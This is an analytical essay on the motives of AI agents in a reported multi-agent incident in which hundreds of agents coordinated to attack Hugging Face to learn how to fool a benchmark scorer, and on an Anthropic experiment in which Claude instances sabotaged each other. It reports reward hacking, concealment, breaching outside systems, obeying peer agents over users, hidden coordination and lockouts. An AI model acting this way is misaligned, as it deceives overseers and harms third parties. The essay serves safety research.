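Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents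 already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack quickly, though some may have contributed only briefly. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents weren't typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents on the board were therefore probably stuck and already looking for a way to cheat, so their motive may not apply to the other agents.

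### What each objective predicts

In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. They did not submit it because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag.

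Predictions from an attributed objective depend on the beliefs attributed along with it. An observer who knew the real scoring rule and assumed that the agents wanted high scores would have expected them to submit their flags and stop. If the observer also knew that the agents falsely believed in a check, the observer would have expected them to look for a way around it. The table compares five objectives on the assumption that the agents held this belief.

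| Attributed objective | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the answers | Agents lose interest once they have the flag | Many kept going for days |
| Learn how the scorer works | Agents leave Hugging Face if it reveals nothing about scoring | Activity fell, but many agents' runs had also ended |
| Each agent raises its own score | Agents share only when it pays, and avoid risks to their own task | Most shared freely, and some took the risks |
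| The group raises everyone's scores | Agents accept a risk whenever the others stand to gain more | Some did, though many of them had little to lose |
| Help peers | Agents do what peers need or ask, even if it doesn't help their own task | Many did |

### Answers or the scorer

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Their most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI analysts read the transcripts and tagged every reason for joining that they found:

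| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Since 97 agents had the first tag and 89 had the second, at least 86 had both, so it is hard to tell from the tags alone which reason mattered more. When the analysts had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

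OpenAI gives a different account, in which agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online were "a primary driver" of the incident. Its technical report also describes the agents as looking for solutions online. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, similarly describes the group as focused on getting the answers to its evaluations. All these accounts appeared on August 26, and Anderson worked from earlier disclosures.

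Part of the disagreement is about whether "answer" means the flag, which the agents already had, or a working way to exploit the specified weakness, which they still lacked. Finding such a method would have satisfied even the check they imagined. A record of another agent's successful attempt could contain such a method, the scorer's response to it, or both, so an agent would search for records in much the same way under either objective.

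Two observations suggest that the agents were more concerned with the scorer than with stealing answers. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to expect a genuine solution anywhere. OpenAI also reports that many agents were still working on Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag because of their reasoning about the scorer. Stealing answers may well explain why some agents started searching there, but it doesn't explain well why so many persisted.

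But learning about the scorer was presumably a means to something else. Kenton and colleagues separated ends from means by making the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it got the cheese. The equivalent here would be to tell the agents, truthfully, that only the flag counted. Agents that cared only about their own scores would submit the flag and leave, while agents that cared about everyone's scores would first make sure the news reached the others. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

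### Whose scores?

The agents shared most of their discoveries without any clear benefit to their own tasks. They preferred work that might help them, and a small fraction stayed focused on their own task. However, Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used the others' work while contributing nothing. Agents rarely proposed explicit trades, in which one offered help in return for the same help.

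This is weaker evidence against self-interest than it may seem. The agents weren't competing, so another agent's success didn't hurt their own chances, and a general method for fooling the scorer would have helped any agent that was stuck. An agent that wanted only its own task to succeed therefore had good reason to keep work on such a method going. Self-interest doesn't explain as well why some agents passed on their notes as their own runs ended, or built tools for tasks they didn't have.

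Those agents might have been pursuing higher scores for the group, or they might have tended to help whoever asked. OpenAI reports that agents adopted goals from one another, and that some stopped reasoning about what would help their own task. One agent recognized that it should not harm real systems outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. It could have done so without working out whether anyone's score would improve.

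The agents could have learned to cooperate during training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them through an official tool, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from this training. The online post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes more specifically that the agents were trained in teams with a shared reward and so learned to give up their own scores. A commenter doubted that companies train models this way. If the agents did learn to cooperate during training, they could have acted like a team because each treated the others as teammates, without any of them having an aim for the whole group.

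### Experiments that risked an agent's own task

The best evidence for a group objective comes from what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments. Some experiments revealed information about the scorer only after an agent had submitted its work, when that agent could no longer use it. Others could permanently break the program the agent was supposed to attack. Agents volunteered for both kinds, and several ended their own runs while giving the board useful information.

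Agents that gave up their tasks so that hundreds of others could succeed were not necessarily putting the group first, because they had almost nothing to give up if they were going to fail anyway. A coordinator often assigned other agents to act as recruiters, and these recruiters looked for agents with little of their computing budget left. Many recruits also believed they were "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen the flag and the scorer would disqualify them for it.

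Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experiment would ruin the volunteer's task but raise each of 300 other agents' chance of passing by one percentage point, for three additional passes on average. If the volunteer values another agent's pass at 5% of its own, it would value the experiment at 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 of its own pass. It would therefore refuse if its own chance of passing were 50% and accept if that chance were close to zero.

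| What the recruit values | 50% chance of passing | Almost no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own score | Refuses | Nearly indifferent |
| Its own score, with slight concern for others | Refuses | Volunteers |
| Everyone's scores equally | Volunteers | Volunteers |

Most of the reported recruits belong in the right-hand column, where slight concern for others and full commitment to the group lead to the same choice. The recruiters' behavior is a little more informative. They chose the volunteers with the least to lose, as a group trying to maximize its total score would. But a recruiter that wanted only to raise its own score might choose the same volunteers, because they were the easiest to persuade.

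Agents with more to lose are more informative about motive. One recruit had a very large budget left and worried about forfeiting its chance. After others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Even this agent put its loss close to zero, because it believed it was poisoned. Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and appears to have given in when a peer argued that it had no score to lose and that the result would help hundreds. Wijk and colleagues aren't certain that it went through with the experiment.

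The agent that first proposed testing the scorer in this way, however, withdrew its own risky test minutes before submitting it. It estimated that the test could help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%. It also thought the evidence for the flag was already strong enough, so withdrawing the test might have been reasonable for the group too. Still, this was the one well-documented agent that thought it had a good chance of passing, and it chose to protect that chance.

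*Liquid intelligence*, another online essay, considers whether cooperating with copies of oneself could be rational for each agent. Before the agents knew which of them would be poisoned, each would have had better prospects if every copy was inclined to volunteer once its own chances were gone. The essay accepts that the incident alone can't rule out this explanation, but considers it empirically weak. It also leaves open why an agent that already believed it was poisoned, and wanted only its own score, would still volunteer.

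Under the real scoring rule, a poisoned agent could still have submitted its flag and passed, so an agent that ruined its run gave up a passing score. An observer who knew this rule but not the agents' false belief would see an enormous sacrifice, even though many of the agents gave up almost nothing given what they believed.

### A few coordinators

A few agents directed many others, which also complicates the idea of a single group objective. One sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent. Its aims were to make a flag look legitimate and to hide that an agent had seen the flag too early. It needed both for itself because it was poisoned. Much of what looks like the group's plan could therefore have been one agent's plan to solve its own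 problem, a problem many others happened to share.

That agent wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. When other agents found a way in on July 11, hundreds left their existing projects and joined. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents. This change is stronger evidence of some common aim than any particular plan is, because the agents dropped one approach for another that seemed more promising. Yet many of them had no clear account of how Hugging Face would help and only hoped to find something useful for the board.

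Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The 11 most important coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall to both the lost runs and the lack of results that could help fool the scorer.

This unplanned intervention is hard to use as evidence of the objective, because the coordinators stopped and the useful results ran out together, and many ordinary participants disappeared too. If only the coordinators had stopped, the fall would suggest that the group's aim depended on them, whereas if only the useful results had run out, it would support the scorer as the objective. A new coordinator was active on July 13, so the group could replace its leaders to some extent.

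Conflicts continued throughout. The agents had conventions for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing a proposal, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky plan before going ahead. Others overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. These conflicts make it unsafe to predict the group's next step by working out what a single well-informed agent would do. They don't rule out a common objective, since people who want the same thing also get in each other's way.

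Some agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that identified the activity as malicious, and OpenAI quotes others. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first complied. If the group's only objective had been higher scores, the email would have been worth trying. The agent that vetoed it had also found the working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, which makes the veto more surprising. But such limits rarely changed what agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human.

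Anderson suggests that contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or that the group may itself have been an agent, less aligned than its members, much as the consultancy teams in the AI Organizations study scored lower on ethics than single agents. The first description seems safer because it accounts for the spread of the attack and for the refusals without assuming that the members' different aims combined into a single one.

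### What the investigators couldn't establish

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on events from July 7 to July 13. They did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances. They also could not rerun the agents with a different scorer, fewer peers or more to lose. Their evidence about motives is therefore mostly what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may differ from what drove the agents' behavior.

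The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was far more than people could read. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze them. They caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately, and they had no time to check the motive tags in detail. OpenAI could redact the published report, but the investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

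These weaknesses affect some attributions more than others. The investigators worried that their AI analysts might make the agents seem more coordinated, or their reasons more admirable, than they were. That bias would inflate the evidence for a group objective and for altruism toward peers. It would be a weaker explanation for why so many agents talked about the scorer, a pattern OpenAI also found when it examined the agents' reasoning.

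### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The agents in the Hugging Face attack had different tasks, but one agent's success did not prevent another's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which success for one agent meant failure for the others. Three instances of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each was instructed to translate the same Python program into a different programming language. None was told at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

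The instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own work as someone else's. The researchers sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one instance won by locking the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the run never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater capability didn't prevent conflict, though. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one instance locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. An observer who stopped watching after the lockout would have attributed the winner's objective to the whole system, which would have been wrong within the next hour.

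Before a truce, the three instances' separate assignments predict their behavior better than any joint objective does. Suppose each instance scores a finished program in its own language as 1 and everything else as 0. Any positively weighted sum of these scores ranks every finished program above a fight that leaves none working, so a single agent maximizing that sum would choose a language and complete the work. The fighting makes sense only if each instance pursued its own assignment while misjudging the others. False beliefs don't reconcile the fight with a joint objective, because they were beliefs about the other instances' intentions, which a single agent controlling all three machines would have no reason to hold.

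When one instance wins by force, the system proceeds toward a single result, but the aim is the winner's. If someone restored the other instances' access, they would probably resume their own translations. The case where the other instances give up is similar, except that they may have changed their minds about what was acceptable. In one run, Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and worried that this could harm real colleagues.

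A truce is a better reason to ascribe an objective to the three together, but the objective depends on what they agreed. In many truces, the instances removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to decide. The objective "keep the system usable until someone resolves the conflict" would then predict what all three do next. It differs from all three assigned objectives and may last only until the human replies.

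In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances instead held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. Rust won in one run, and the instances assigned Go and TypeScript gave up their instructions and left the Rust version in place. "Use the language that wins the agreed test" is a real candidate for a joint objective, because it predicts that the losing instances will stop pursuing what their users requested. It also resembles the commitments Pettit looks for in group agents.

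However, the Rust instance had its own reason to propose the tournament, since it expected to win. It also looked for measures that would seem neutral while favoring Rust. Proposing the tournament served both the joint objective and its own assignment, so its cooperation is weak evidence that it had accepted the joint objective. The losers' concessions are better evidence. It is unknown whether the winner would also have conceded, because in the reported result it didn't have to. An observer who predicted the outcome from the assigned objective would have been wrong for two of the three users, because the agents had found a way to cooperate.
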